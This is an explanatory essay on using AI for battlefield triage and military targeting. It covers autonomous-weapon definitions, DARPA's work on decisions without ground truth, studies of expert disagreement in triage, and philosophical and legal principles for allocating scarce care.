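# AI in Military and Medical Life-and-Death Decisions Where Experts Disagree

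## Decision support, triage and targeting: the basic terms

Researchers and armed forces are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into two kinds of life-and-death decision, triage and targeting. Triage means sorting patients by priority when staff cannot treat them all at once. Targeting means choosing whom or what to attack in war. Both involve many factual questions that software can help answer, such as how much blood a casualty has lost or whether the vehicle in a satellite image is a tank. Both also require contested judgements, on which competent, informed experts continue to disagree, such as whether a medic may favour a soldier from her own unit or how many civilian deaths it is acceptable to risk in a particular strike.

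Engineers build and test a machine learning model by comparing its output with ground truth, the answers they take as correct. This is difficult when experts disagree about the right answer. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up the In the Moment programme to work on this problem, mainly in battlefield triage. The same problem arises when militaries use software to help pick targets.

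### The steps of triage

Triage starts when there are more casualties than the available staff, equipment or transport can handle. Procedures differ between services but follow roughly the same order. The medic first sorts everyone quickly, often just by calling out to them. People who can walk to a collection point are probably in no immediate danger. The medic goes first to anyone who lies still and doesn't answer. The medic then briefly checks each person's breathing, pulse, bleeding and response to commands, stopping only for quick treatment that may save a life, such as tightening a tourniquet or opening an airway.

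The medic then puts each casualty into one of the four usual categories. *Immediate* casualties will probably die without prompt treatment and have a fair chance with it. *Delayed* casualties have serious injuries but can wait some hours for treatment without much added risk. *Minimal* casualties have minor injuries, such as cuts and sprains, and can often look after themselves or each other. *Expectant* casualties are unlikely to survive with the care available, so they receive pain relief and comfort while the medic works on others. This last category depends on supplies as much as on the wound. A patient with burns might be expectant on a hillside with one medic but immediate outside a large hospital. Medics repeat the sorting as patients worsen or help arrives.

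Evacuation needs its own ranking, because two people can both urgently need a surgeon when the helicopter has room for only one.

### One seat, two casualties

Suppose a medic has one evacuation seat and two casualties. A is a wounded enemy prisoner, and B is from the medic's own unit. The case and its figures are invented.

| Casualty | Chance of survival without evacuation | Chance of survival with evacuation | Gain from the seat |
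|---|---|---|---|
| A, enemy prisoner | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| B, own unit | 60% | 95% | 35 points |

If A gets the seat, the expected number of survivors is 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40. If B gets it, it is 0.30 + 0.95 = 1.25. Of ten experienced medics, six send A and four send B.

All ten medics can accept every percentage in the table and still disagree about who should get the seat. Some of the four who would send B may believe that a medic owes more to comrades than to a captured enemy. Others may want above all to avoid losing both casualties. If the two casualties' fates are independent, sending A leaves an 8% chance that both die (0.20 × 0.40), while sending B leaves a 3.5% chance (0.70 × 0.05). That gives these medics a reason to send B regardless of which side B is on.

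### How a model is trained and scored

Supervised learning is the standard way to build a model for a task like this. Developers collect past cases and attach a label to each. For a model that estimates survival, a case is a record of injuries and vital signs, and the label is whether the patient lived. The model is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn the record into a probability of survival, such as 0.7.

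A loss function then measures how far this probability lies from the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled outcome. If the patient lived, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36; if the patient died, it is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Working through the whole collection, an algorithm repeatedly shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Developers score the model on cases they kept out of training. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of these cases on which the model's answer matches the label.

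Nothing in this procedure checks the labels. Training and scoring both treat them as true, so somebody has to know the answers before the work begins. With survival this is mostly a safe assumption, because the patient lived or died and a hospital wrote it down. (Mostly: each past casualty either got a seat or did not, so no record holds both outcomes for one person, and developers have to estimate the missing one from similar patients. That is a hard problem, but a factual one.)

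No later event shows who should get the seat, so developers have to ask people for that label. Six of the ten medics answer A and four disagree. If each medic's answer counts as a separate test item, a model that always answers A is 60% accurate, and no model given only the case, and not which medic is answering, can expect to do better. If the developers take a majority vote first, the single label becomes A and the same model scores 100%, but only because the vote discarded four medics' answers.

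### Recommending, deciding and attacking

People debating "AI in war" in public often conflate three things that differ in who makes the choice. A decision support system is software that sorts information, ranks options or recommends an action to a person who formally decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that such systems may indicate relevant information, predict what will happen or recommend what to do. In the evacuation case, software might show both casualties' vital signs, estimate the four survival percentages, or put "send A" on the medic's screen. Only the last directly answers the contested question, but the other two can also influence the medic's choice. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a system that ranks possible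 targets influences which ones its user sees and concentrates on.

Delegation means letting another person or a machine make decisions without approving each one. If the software assigns the seat itself and the crew loads whomever it selects, the medic has delegated the decision, even though no weapon is involved.

"Autonomous weapon" is a narrower term for a weapon to which people have delegated the selection and attack of targets. The US Department of Defense's governing directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies the term to a weapon system that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. People make a general decision in advance, typically about a type of target, and the weapon determines which particular object or person fits. It need not contain any AI. Some classifications include landmines,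 and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radar emitters. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not autonomous in this sense, however advanced it is.

The difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision support system matters most when the software is wrong. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something intervenes. When a decision support system makes the same mistake, Blanchard and Bruun observe, the mistake causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. That protects civilians only to the extent that the person is able and inclined to doubt the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, weakens this protection.

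The same equipment can also serve as either decision support or an autonomous weapon. The American Patriot air-defence system detects and selects targets. In its manual mode the operator decides whether to fire, and in its "auto-fire" mode the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that any division between the two categories has to depend on the particular use.

States have not agreed on a treaty about autonomous weapons, partly because they dispute the definitions. In November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two years to work out an instrument, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They did not settle whether it would be legally binding.

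### In, on and off the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role in the process. A human is *in the loop* when they approve each action, *on the loop* when they supervise the system and can stop it, and *off the loop* when they take no part once the system runs. With the evacuation software, a medic in the loop has to confirm A before anyone moves. A medic on the loop watches the crew load A and can stop them. If the medic is off the loop, the software gives the crew a name and the medic learns of it later.

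These phrases match the Pentagon's categories only loosely. "In the loop" corresponds roughly to what the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon, one meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The category includes many "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves after launch, because such a missile carries out a decision that a human has already made, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence policy. "On the loop" is closest to the "operator-supervised" weapon, which the Pentagon counts as a kind of autonomous weapon, so an official can truthfully describe a system as both supervised and autonomous.

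It is less clear how specific a "specific target group" must be. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for them one by one, it is hard to say whether the operator or the software selected those targets.

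The doctrine for using a weapon can also differ from what the weapon is built to do. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final call on each attack, which would put a human in the loop. An armed force could remove that step without building a new drone.

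According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions" and predicts a shift to ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". The prediction appears in a chapter about the future, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The White House has also ordered an update of the 2023 directive, so the American definitions may change.

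### How a target is found, approved and struck

Military manuals divide targeting in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of these divisions into four phases: commanders set the overall goals; staff identify targets, build lists and choose the means of attack; forces carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result. The phases often overlap or happen in reverse order. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners already know about, while dynamic targeting covers those that emerge during an operation, when the same steps may have to be completed in minutes.

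Within these phases, different people handle a target in turn. Analysts find it using satellite images, intercepted messages, phone locations or reports from people on the ground. They or their colleagues then nominate it, which means placing it on a list with the evidence, a priority and usually an estimate of the civilian harm an attack would cause. An authorised commander approves or rejects the attack. According to the War on the Rocks essay, British doctrine has a legal adviser consider at this point whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser consider whether it should. If the commander approves, a crew or a weapon locates the target again, tracks it and attacks. The damage is then assessed to inform the next round of decisions.

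An autonomous weapon operates only in the mission itself. Decision support has a much wider scope. Blanchard and Bruun find reports of its use in nominating and ranking targets, but they think its use to help with overarching goals is still more hoped for than practiced.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature from a group that monitors civilian harm, follows an invented attack through these steps. A phone enters a monitored area around a disused community centre and sends a text message that software translates as including the words "launching soon". The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man, then combines his calls, social media contacts and movements into a score from 1 to 10 for how likely he is to be in the opposing army. He scores seven, the lowest score the system classifies as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part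 of it and confirms. Command signs off and sends a surveillance drone. The drone's software reports men of military age loading crates into trucks, and the analyst urgently recommends a strike.

Airwars wrote the story to illustrate dangers, so it doesn't show how often real analysts skip evidence. It does show how a setting that looks technical can contain a value judgement. Whether the man belongs to the opposing army is a question of fact, even if the data are poor evidence for it. Setting the cut-off at seven rather than eight requires a value judgement, because a lower cut-off identifies more fighters but also marks more civilians for attack. Whoever set it chose that trade-off before this man's phone appeared, and though humans are in the loop throughout, none of them makes that choice.

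### Three rules of the law of war

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, holds that the law of war applies to AI as to every other means of fighting. Three rules of that law apply to every strike.

- Distinction: attackers may direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
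- Precautions: they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, for example by choosing a different weapon or hour.

Software can supply information for all three, such as by identifying a vehicle or estimating how many people are in a building. In the ICRC's view, machines may carry out some of these technical tasks, but the duty to comply with the law falls on the people who use them. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine for themselves whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment.

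## What it means for a decision to have no ground truth

DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the March solicitation for bids on the programme of the same name, defines a difficult decision as one where "trusted decision-makers frequently disagree; no right answer exists", and where uncertainty, time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values make the choice harder. This definition combines two separate claims, that experts disagree and that no right answer exists. A survey of experts can establish whether they disagree, but not whether the question has a right answer.

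DARPA nevertheless infers from disagreement that there is no right answer. In the solicitation, it first says that developers cannot establish conventional ground truth in these domains because people will often disagree about the right answer. It then says that the domains have no right answer and that "consequently, ground truth does not exist". The launch announcement, DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), contains both claims, with "no agreed upon right answer" in one paragraph and "no right answer exists" in another. DARPA (2025) made the safer claim in a later notice to small businesses, which asked for work on difficult decisions "where experts often disagree".

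Experts can disagree even when there is a right answer. The announcement notes that radiologists looking at the same scan may dispute the boundary of an organ or a diseased area. But how far a tumour extends into the surrounding tissue doesn't depend on where they draw the line, and a surgeon can sometimes find out. Experts can also agree when there is no right answer. Ten medics from the same training course might all choose the same casualty out of habit, even if neither choice was better.

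When experts disagree, a developer has no agreed labels, and what to do about it depends on why they disagree. The experts may lack a fact, they may hold different values, or there may be no best option.

### A fact that nobody observed

Doctors treating a comatose patient after a cardiac arrest have to judge whether the patient could wake up. If they think not, the family will usually agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Nobody then learns whether the patient would have recovered with more time.

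*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examines 2,676 such patients from one American medical centre. Treatment was withdrawn from 1,650 of them, so whether they would have recovered is unknown. Specialists from a panel of 38 reviewed many of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery had treatment continued. The researchers then trained models using ten ways of handling the missing outcomes. One assumed that every withdrawal had been correct, and another used the most optimistic of three specialists' estimates.

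The ten models performed almost equally well on patients whose outcomes were known. Their scores for ranking patients who recovered above those who did not ranged from 0.921 to 0.927, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their predictions differed widely for patients whose outcomes were unknown. Clinicians often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for considering withdrawal. The model trained on the most optimistic estimates put 0.6% of these patients at or below that threshold, while the model trained to treat past withdrawals as correct put 52% there. For one patient, one model predicted a chance of recovery above 70% and another predicted a chance below 5%.

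Schoeffer and colleagues describe the missing labels as indeterminate in the world, not just unknown. This claim is stronger than the example requires. If a patient's brain was already too damaged for the patient to wake, there was a fact about recovery that the doctors could not see. If recovery depended on chance events over the following days, there may have been only a probability, not a yes-or-no fact. Even then, 5% and 70% cannot both be the right probability for the same patient on the same evidence.

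The specialists' estimates do not supply the missing outcomes. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients, 1,429 of them with unobservable outcomes, and treated the estimates as evidence of what experts believe. They warn that the experts' disagreement may reflect uncertainty that nobody can remove, so averaging the estimates may not bring anyone closer to the truth. Statisticians often make a different assumption, treating several experts' labels as noisy readings of one true label.

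### The same facts and different values

The medics choosing between the prisoner and their comrade accept the same survival figures, so they disagree over values. One sign of a dispute over values is that the two sides would still disagree if they knew everything they could want to know about the casualties.

*ALIGN* (2025), a paper on steering language models towards chosen values, gives an example in which a model makes different decisions from identical medical information. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, and the thief's injuries are worse. The unadjusted model chooses to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When set to give high weight to moral desert, it chooses to treat the other person first on grounds of "moral merit".

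However, a model can produce disagreement where doctors agree. Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger (2026) interviewed 14 military and 12 civilian physicians in Germany for *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*. All 26 rejected social criteria for triage, and they broadly agreed on trying to maximise the number of survivors. Military doctors described comradeship as an emotional burden when treating soldiers they knew. Interviews with 26 people cannot show what the profession thinks, and doctors may choose differently under fire than they say they would in an interview. Still, experts agree on some values, so anyone who claims they are divided on a value has to check.

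Division is easier to find among the general public. In *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?*, a German survey, 28.3% of respondents would treat younger casualties first and 53.5% would not. This disagreement may not be purely about values, because some respondents may have assumed that younger people are more likely to survive, a factual belief that better information could change.

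### Neither better nor equal

Even a person with settled values and all the facts may find no best option. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. This is impossible with numbers, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The usual argument that values differ from numbers in this way relies on a small improvement to one of the options.

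Suppose an unconscious soldier has a crushed leg. He has a 95% chance of survival if surgeons amputate at once and a 90% chance if they operate to save the leg (the figures are again invented). After careful thought, a surgeon judges that neither option is better. If the options were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it better, so raising the 90% to 91% would make saving the leg the better choice. Many people would be just as undecided at 91%, and if they are right to be, the options were not equal in the first place.

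Raz took such options to be incomparable, so that reason permits either and the person simply chooses. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argued that they are comparable but stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she called being "on a par". Her argument, applied to the soldier, starts with an operation that would save the leg but give him only a 20% chance of survival. That is clearly worse than amputation, so the two are comparable. If the chance of survival then rises one point at a time to 90%, it would be strange for any single point to make comparison impossible. On this reasoning, the options are still comparable at 90%, even though neither is better and they are not equal.

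Both philosophers rely on the surgeon's verdict that neither option is better. A critic could reply that one option may be better without her being able to tell which, so an extra percentage point might not end her doubt. John Broome has argued that the word "better" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair. Someone who sees only the surgeon's hesitation cannot tell these explanations apart, so it is hard to show that any real triage decision has no ground truth.

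A decision with no single right answer may still have many wrong ones. Surgeons may disagree about which of two operations to perform on a wounded soldier, but leaving the soldier untreated is worse than either. Developers can test whether a model avoids such wrong answers.

### Telling carelessness from disagreement

Experts also give different answers because one of them misread a number or was tired. Researchers can look for this by giving the same expert the same case again once she has had time to forget her first answer.

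Suppose two medics hold identical views, but each slips at random on 10% of yes-or-no cases. They give the same answer when neither slips or both do, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. By the same calculation, a medic who judges the same cases twice repeats her earlier answer 82% of the time. So if slips are the only cause of disagreement, medics should agree with one another about as often as with themselves. If they agree with one another much less often, they probably differ in some lasting way.

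Researchers can then supply missing facts, such as a blood-pressure reading or an agreed estimate of survival, and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, it was about those facts. Otherwise, people may hold different values or interpret the same evidence differently.

Both checks need a measure of agreement, and the raw percentage is a poor one because people sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each answer, then

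κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here are two medics who have each sorted the same 100 casualties:

| | Medic 2: immediate | Medic 2: not immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Medic 1: immediate | 35 | 15 |
| Medic 1: not immediate | 15 | 35 |

The two medics agree on 70 of the 100 cases. Each answers "immediate" half the time, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the cases, or 50. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

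The correction for chance matters most when one answer is rare. If two medics each call only 10 casualties in 100 "immediate", they would agree on 82 by chance. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is 0.44, hardly better than before. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". These labels don't measure how much harm the remaining disagreements do.

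### How far triage professionals agree

In *Alternative Destination Transport?*, a paramedic and an emergency physician each rated 503 real ambulance patients as emergent, urgent or neither. They agreed on 71.8%. Chance would have produced about 41.5% agreement, given how often each group used each category, so kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is roughly 0.52. Some of the disagreement may reflect timing, since a patient can improve or worsen on the way to hospital.

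Written cases remove that difficulty, because everyone sees the same patient. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026) asked 34 Swedish ambulance nurses to sort 30 written cases into four colour-coded levels of urgency. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles many raters and ordered categories. By its stricter convention, anything below 0.67 is poor. Alpha was 0.60, and it fell to 0.47 when the researchers merged the levels into high and low urgency. The nurses all agreed on three cases, but their ratings spanned all four levels on nine others. Neither experience nor specialist education predicted how urgent a nurse judged the patients to be.

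In one of those nine cases, nearly all the disagreement arose after the nurses had scored the patient. Based only on vital signs and the other scored items, 33 of the 34 nurses arrived at green, the least urgent level. They then had to decide whether anything else in the description counted as a listed warning sign, and whether to raise the level on their own judgement. In the end, 12 chose green, 5 yellow, 6 orange and 11 red.

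In *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* (Gyedu, Agbedinu and colleagues, 2016), 59 medical students and 43 junior doctors sorted 25 written cases into four triage levels. Kappa between raters was only 0.28 for the students and 0.29 for the doctors. A week later, ten people from each group sorted ten of the cases again, and 77% of the students' answers and 74% of the doctors' exactly matched their earlier ones. If people use the four levels about equally often, that is a kappa of roughly 0.65 to 0.7, far above the agreement between different people, so carelessness explains only part of the disagreement. But none of the trainees had been trained in the scale, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from people who misunderstood the rules and misapplied them consistently.

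Trained nurses also make errors. De Souza, Chianca and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, retested 153 Brazilian nurses on 28 cases that specialists had already screened for clarity. The nurses' answers on the level of risk agreed with their own earlier answers at a kappa of 0.70. In the first round, the full group of 361 nurses had agreed with the official answers at a kappa of 0.69. With cases this clear, a good deal of the error may be inconsistency.

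Intensive-care specialists disagree to a similar degree when given identical data. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) had 11 consultants rate the severity of the same 60 cases from six measurements, then trained one model on each consultant's ratings. On 2,600 new records, the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255. This figure measures agreement between the models rather than the consultants, and training each model on so few cases probably lowered it, but the models differed only in whose ratings they used.

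Following a rule can increase agreement. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, a study of admission to intensive care, agreement was 0.51 when physicians set priorities themselves and 0.61 when they followed an algorithm. But people who agree can still be wrong. In *Validity and reliability of the South African Triage Scale in prehospital providers*, 102 ambulance staff in Cape Town reached "substantial" agreement with one another but matched the official answer in only 56.5% of responses. The official answers are also human judgments. For the Ghanaian test, 18 emergency doctors and nurses rated the cases separately and then worked towards a consensus on each patient's "true" urgency.

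Agreement varies with the triage scale and the setting. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, a review of triage scales for children, rates overall agreement as substantial. An older review, *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, rated nine of the ten reliability studies it relied on as low quality. All this research concerns how urgently patients need care, which is largely a medical question, so it is little help in estimating how often experts would disagree over the choice between a prisoner and a comrade whose chances of survival are known.

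### From disagreement to no moral facts

Perhaps DARPA's inference works for the moral part of these decisions, even if it fails for tumours. The best-known argument of this kind comes from J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* (1977). In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People disagree deeply and persistently about moral questions.
2. The best explanation is that they have grown up in different ways of life. It is less plausible that they are all perceiving objective moral facts, most of them badly.
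3. If we can explain people's moral judgements without such facts, we have no good reason to believe in them.
4. So there are probably no objective moral facts.

Mackie knew that scientists disagree too. He thought their disputes usually come from guesses based on inadequate evidence, whereas people tend to approve of monogamy, for example, because they live monogamously. He also argued separately that objective moral facts would be very strange, unlike anything else we know of.

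Moral realists, who believe there are such facts, have a reply to each step. They answer the first premise by saying that much apparent moral disagreement is about something other than morality. For example, two medics may both want to save as many people as possible but disagree about who will survive. Mackie accepted that shared principles explain some disagreements, but thought many moral reactions are too immediate to come from applying a principle.

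The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Realists can explain moral error as they explain other errors, by self-interest, loyalty or the difficulty of the question. A medic's affection for her comrade could distort her view of what she owes the prisoner, just as it could distort her estimate of his wounds. But a realist who calls her loyalty a distortion must already assume that it should not count. Mackie's defender has a similar problem, since showing where a belief came from does not show that it is false.

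Philosophers also persistently disagree about the third premise. If lasting disagreement among informed people were enough to show that a question has no answer, the question of whether Mackie is right would have no answer either. A defender can fairly reply that the argument depends on how best to explain moral disagreement, and that disagreement in philosophy has a different explanation. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that disagreement alone is not enough.

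Even if Mackie is right, his conclusion is too broad for DARPA's purpose. DARPA needs to distinguish difficult decisions from ordinary ones, but Mackie's conclusion applies to every moral judgement, including those on which all medics agree. If he is right, it is not an objective fact that a medic must not shoot the prisoner to free up the seat.

### What to believe when a colleague disagrees

Suppose there is a right answer about who should get the seat, and a medic is 80% confident that it is A, the prisoner. She then learns that a colleague with the same information, training and record of good judgement is 80% confident that it is B. Philosophers call such a colleague an epistemic peer, and they disagree about how much the medic should change her mind.

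In David Christensen's well-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident, since neither has a reason to think the other made the mistake. Adam Elga defends the similar equal weight view, on which you should trust yourself over a peer no more than you would have before the dispute began. On this view, the medic's confidence should fall to about 50%.

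Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the original evidence. If only one friend added up correctly, the evidence supported that friend's answer all along, and that friend may be entitled to stay more confident. This advice is hard to follow because both friends think they added up correctly.

Moral disputes also raise the question of who counts as a peer. Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related questions, so each side has reason, by its own standards, to think the other's moral judgement less reliable. The medic may think the same of a colleague who always puts comrades first. But with no ground truth to check their judgements against, neither can point to a record of being right about such cases.

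Suppose her confidence does drop to 50%. The helicopter is still about to leave, and she can't divide the seat between A and B. Sending nobody would lower the expected number of survivors to 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90, compared with 1.40 if A goes and 1.25 if B goes, and both medics would reject that option. She still has to choose between A and B, so she needs a further rule for acting when unsure which moral view is correct, and people disagree about those rules too.

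Delaying a decision makes more sense when it can reveal a missing fact. A comatose patient may take several days to wake, so doctors who disagree about the prognosis can learn more by continuing life support, while withdrawing it ends that chance. But if another patient needs the same bed, waiting deprives that patient of care.

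## Who is treated first: what medical ethics and law have settled

Hospitals faced choices like the medic's decision about who gets the evacuation seat long before anyone proposed giving such choices to software. Committees have had to decide who gets kidney machines, donated hearts and vaccines, and philosophers have argued over the principles involved. The law of war also governs the order in which medics treat the wounded. These precedents, arguments and laws leave more than one defensible answer, but they exclude some of the reasons medics might give for their choices.

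### Eight principles for one seat

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, examine eight principles for sharing out scarce treatment. They argue that medical facts alone can't settle who should get it. Doctors can estimate how long a patient will live after a transplant, but somebody still has to judge whether that outweighs another patient's youth or greater need.

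To apply the principles to the seat, the medic needs a few more facts. Suppose A, the enemy prisoner, is 50 and would live another 30 years if he survives his wounds. B, from the medic's own unit, is 20, would live another 60 years and reached the medic first.

| Principle | Who gets the seat | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | A | 1.40 expected survivors, against 1.25 |
| Save the most life-years | B | 0.35 × 60 = 21 expected years gained, against 0.50 × 30 = 15 |
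| Sickest first | A | 30% chance of survival without the seat, against 60% |
| Youngest first | B | 20 years old, against 50 |
| First come, first served | B | Reached the medic first |
| Lottery | Either | Chance decides |
| Usefulness to others | Unclear | Depends on who would go on to save more people |
| Reward for past service | Unclear | Depends on whose service counts |

Persad and colleagues would combine the principles that only omit relevant considerations and discard those that include irrelevant ones. They discard first come, first served because it favours people with money, connections and fast transport. On a battlefield, it would favour whoever was wounded nearest the medic. They also discard sickest first, because it ignores how much each patient can gain and because being sickest today is a poor guide to who is worst off. A patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may be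 worse off next year than one who is in crisis now.

They concede that sickest first makes more sense when the shortage is temporary. In an evacuation, if a second helicopter is an hour away and B can wait, sending A now may save both, though the medic may be wrong about the second helicopter.

A lottery is quick, needs little information and is hard to corrupt, but it gives the same chance to a patient who would gain 40 years and one who would gain four months. Choosing patients by their usefulness has a worse history. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines partly by "social worth" and number of dependants, and critics objected that they favoured parents and churchgoers. Persad and colleagues would consider usefulness only in some public health emergencies, for example to vaccinate the workers who make the vaccine. They would reward past service only when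 irreplaceable people have made serious sacrifices. It's hard to see how even this exception would settle the case of the seat, since A and B were both wounded serving their countries.

Persad and colleagues' own proposal, the complete lives system, combines youngest-first priority, life expectancy, saving the most lives and lotteries. In emergencies, it also considers a person's usefulness. It gives the highest priority to people between roughly 15 and 40, who have begun plans and relationships that need a full life to complete. Critics call this ageism. Persad and colleagues reply that everyone who is 65 was once 25, so the rule treats people differently at different ages but doesn't permanently favour any group.

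Most soldiers fall within the favoured ages, so the system would seldom help a medic choose between two of them. It gives a reason to choose B, who is younger, and a reason to choose A, who would gain more from the seat. Persad and colleagues describe the system as "not an algorithm, but a framework" and give no weights, so anyone programming it would have to decide how many points of survival are worth 30 years of age.

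Health economists use the quality-adjusted life-year as a formula for one version of this trade-off. A British scale that Persad and colleagues cite counts a year with moderately impaired mobility as 0.85 of a healthy year, so ten such years equal 8.5 healthy ones. The formula gives a definite answer, but under it a patient who already uses a wheelchair has a weaker claim to be saved. It also makes no distinction between giving many years to a few people and giving a few years to many, if the total is the same.

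The public may not want a single principle either. Cookson and Dolan report in *Principles of justice in health care rationing* that people who met in small groups to discuss a choice between four patients seemed to support a mixture of need, total benefit and equality.

### Whether numbers count

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that anyone has a general duty to save the most lives. He imagined a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. If David owned the drug, he could use it himself without wronging anybody. Taurek claimed that what David may do for himself, any other owner of the drug may do for him, unless that owner has a special duty to the others.

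Taurek saw no reason to count five deaths as worse than one, because nobody suffers the combined loss. Each of the five would lose his own life, and the other four deaths would not add to his loss. Given a choice between saving one stranger and saving five, Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other. Sanders extends the case to ten billion against one.

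Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejects Taurek's step from what David may do to what the other owner may do. David may put himself first because the life at stake is his own, and that permission doesn't extend to a rescuer who loses nothing either way. Taurek's step would also let a rescuer save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life, because the first stranger would have been allowed to save his own arm. Taurek accepted this result, but Parfit considers it a reason to reject the argument.

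Parfit also sees nothing mysterious in adding up losses. Fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each. He thinks saving the larger group shows equal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

T. M. Scanlon tried to reach the same conclusion without adding up losses. With one stranger on each side, their claims balance. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the newcomer can complain that his life made no difference. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objects that the newcomer's claim tips the balance only when combined with the claim of the person beside him, so Scanlon is still weighing groups.

 

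Parfit's reply seems decisive in cases like fifty against one, but a lottery still has some appeal when the numbers are close. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* gives the example of 1,000,000 people against 1,000,001, where giving everyone a chance may matter more than saving one extra life. A medic might feel the same about a choice between 1.40 and 1.25 expected survivors.

She would then have to decide whether to give A and B an equal chance of the seat or an equal chance of survival. In Taurek's case these are the same, because everyone who goes without the drug dies. Here, a coin toss for the seat would leave A with a 55% chance of survival (half of 80% plus half of 30%) and B with 77.5%. To give each the same chance of survival, about 68%, the medic would need a lottery that sends A about 76% of the time. A programmer who wanted to treat the two casualties equally would have to choose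 between these lotteries.

Taurek allowed numbers to matter in one way. Suppose a rescue ship belongs to everyone on a volcanic island, and its captain can reach either a large group in the north or a handful of people in the south. Before the eruption, none of the islanders knew where they would be. Each had reason to agree that the ship should go to the larger group, because that rule gave each of them the best chance of rescue. The captain's duty to go north comes from this agreement. The justification would fail if some islanders had already known they would be in the south, because the rule would have given them a worse chance than the rest.

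An army could defend a rule of saving the most lives to its own soldiers by pointing out that few of them know beforehand how badly they will be wounded, so each has reason to agree to it. Enemy prisoners took no part in that agreement. But soldiers on both sides might be captured, so before the fighting starts, each has reason to want enemy medics to treat prisoners by the same rule as their own wounded.

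### Article 12

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, states that "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". It also prohibits adverse distinctions based on nationality, race, religion, political opinions and similar grounds. The ICRC states that nationality therefore cannot justify treating one patient before another.

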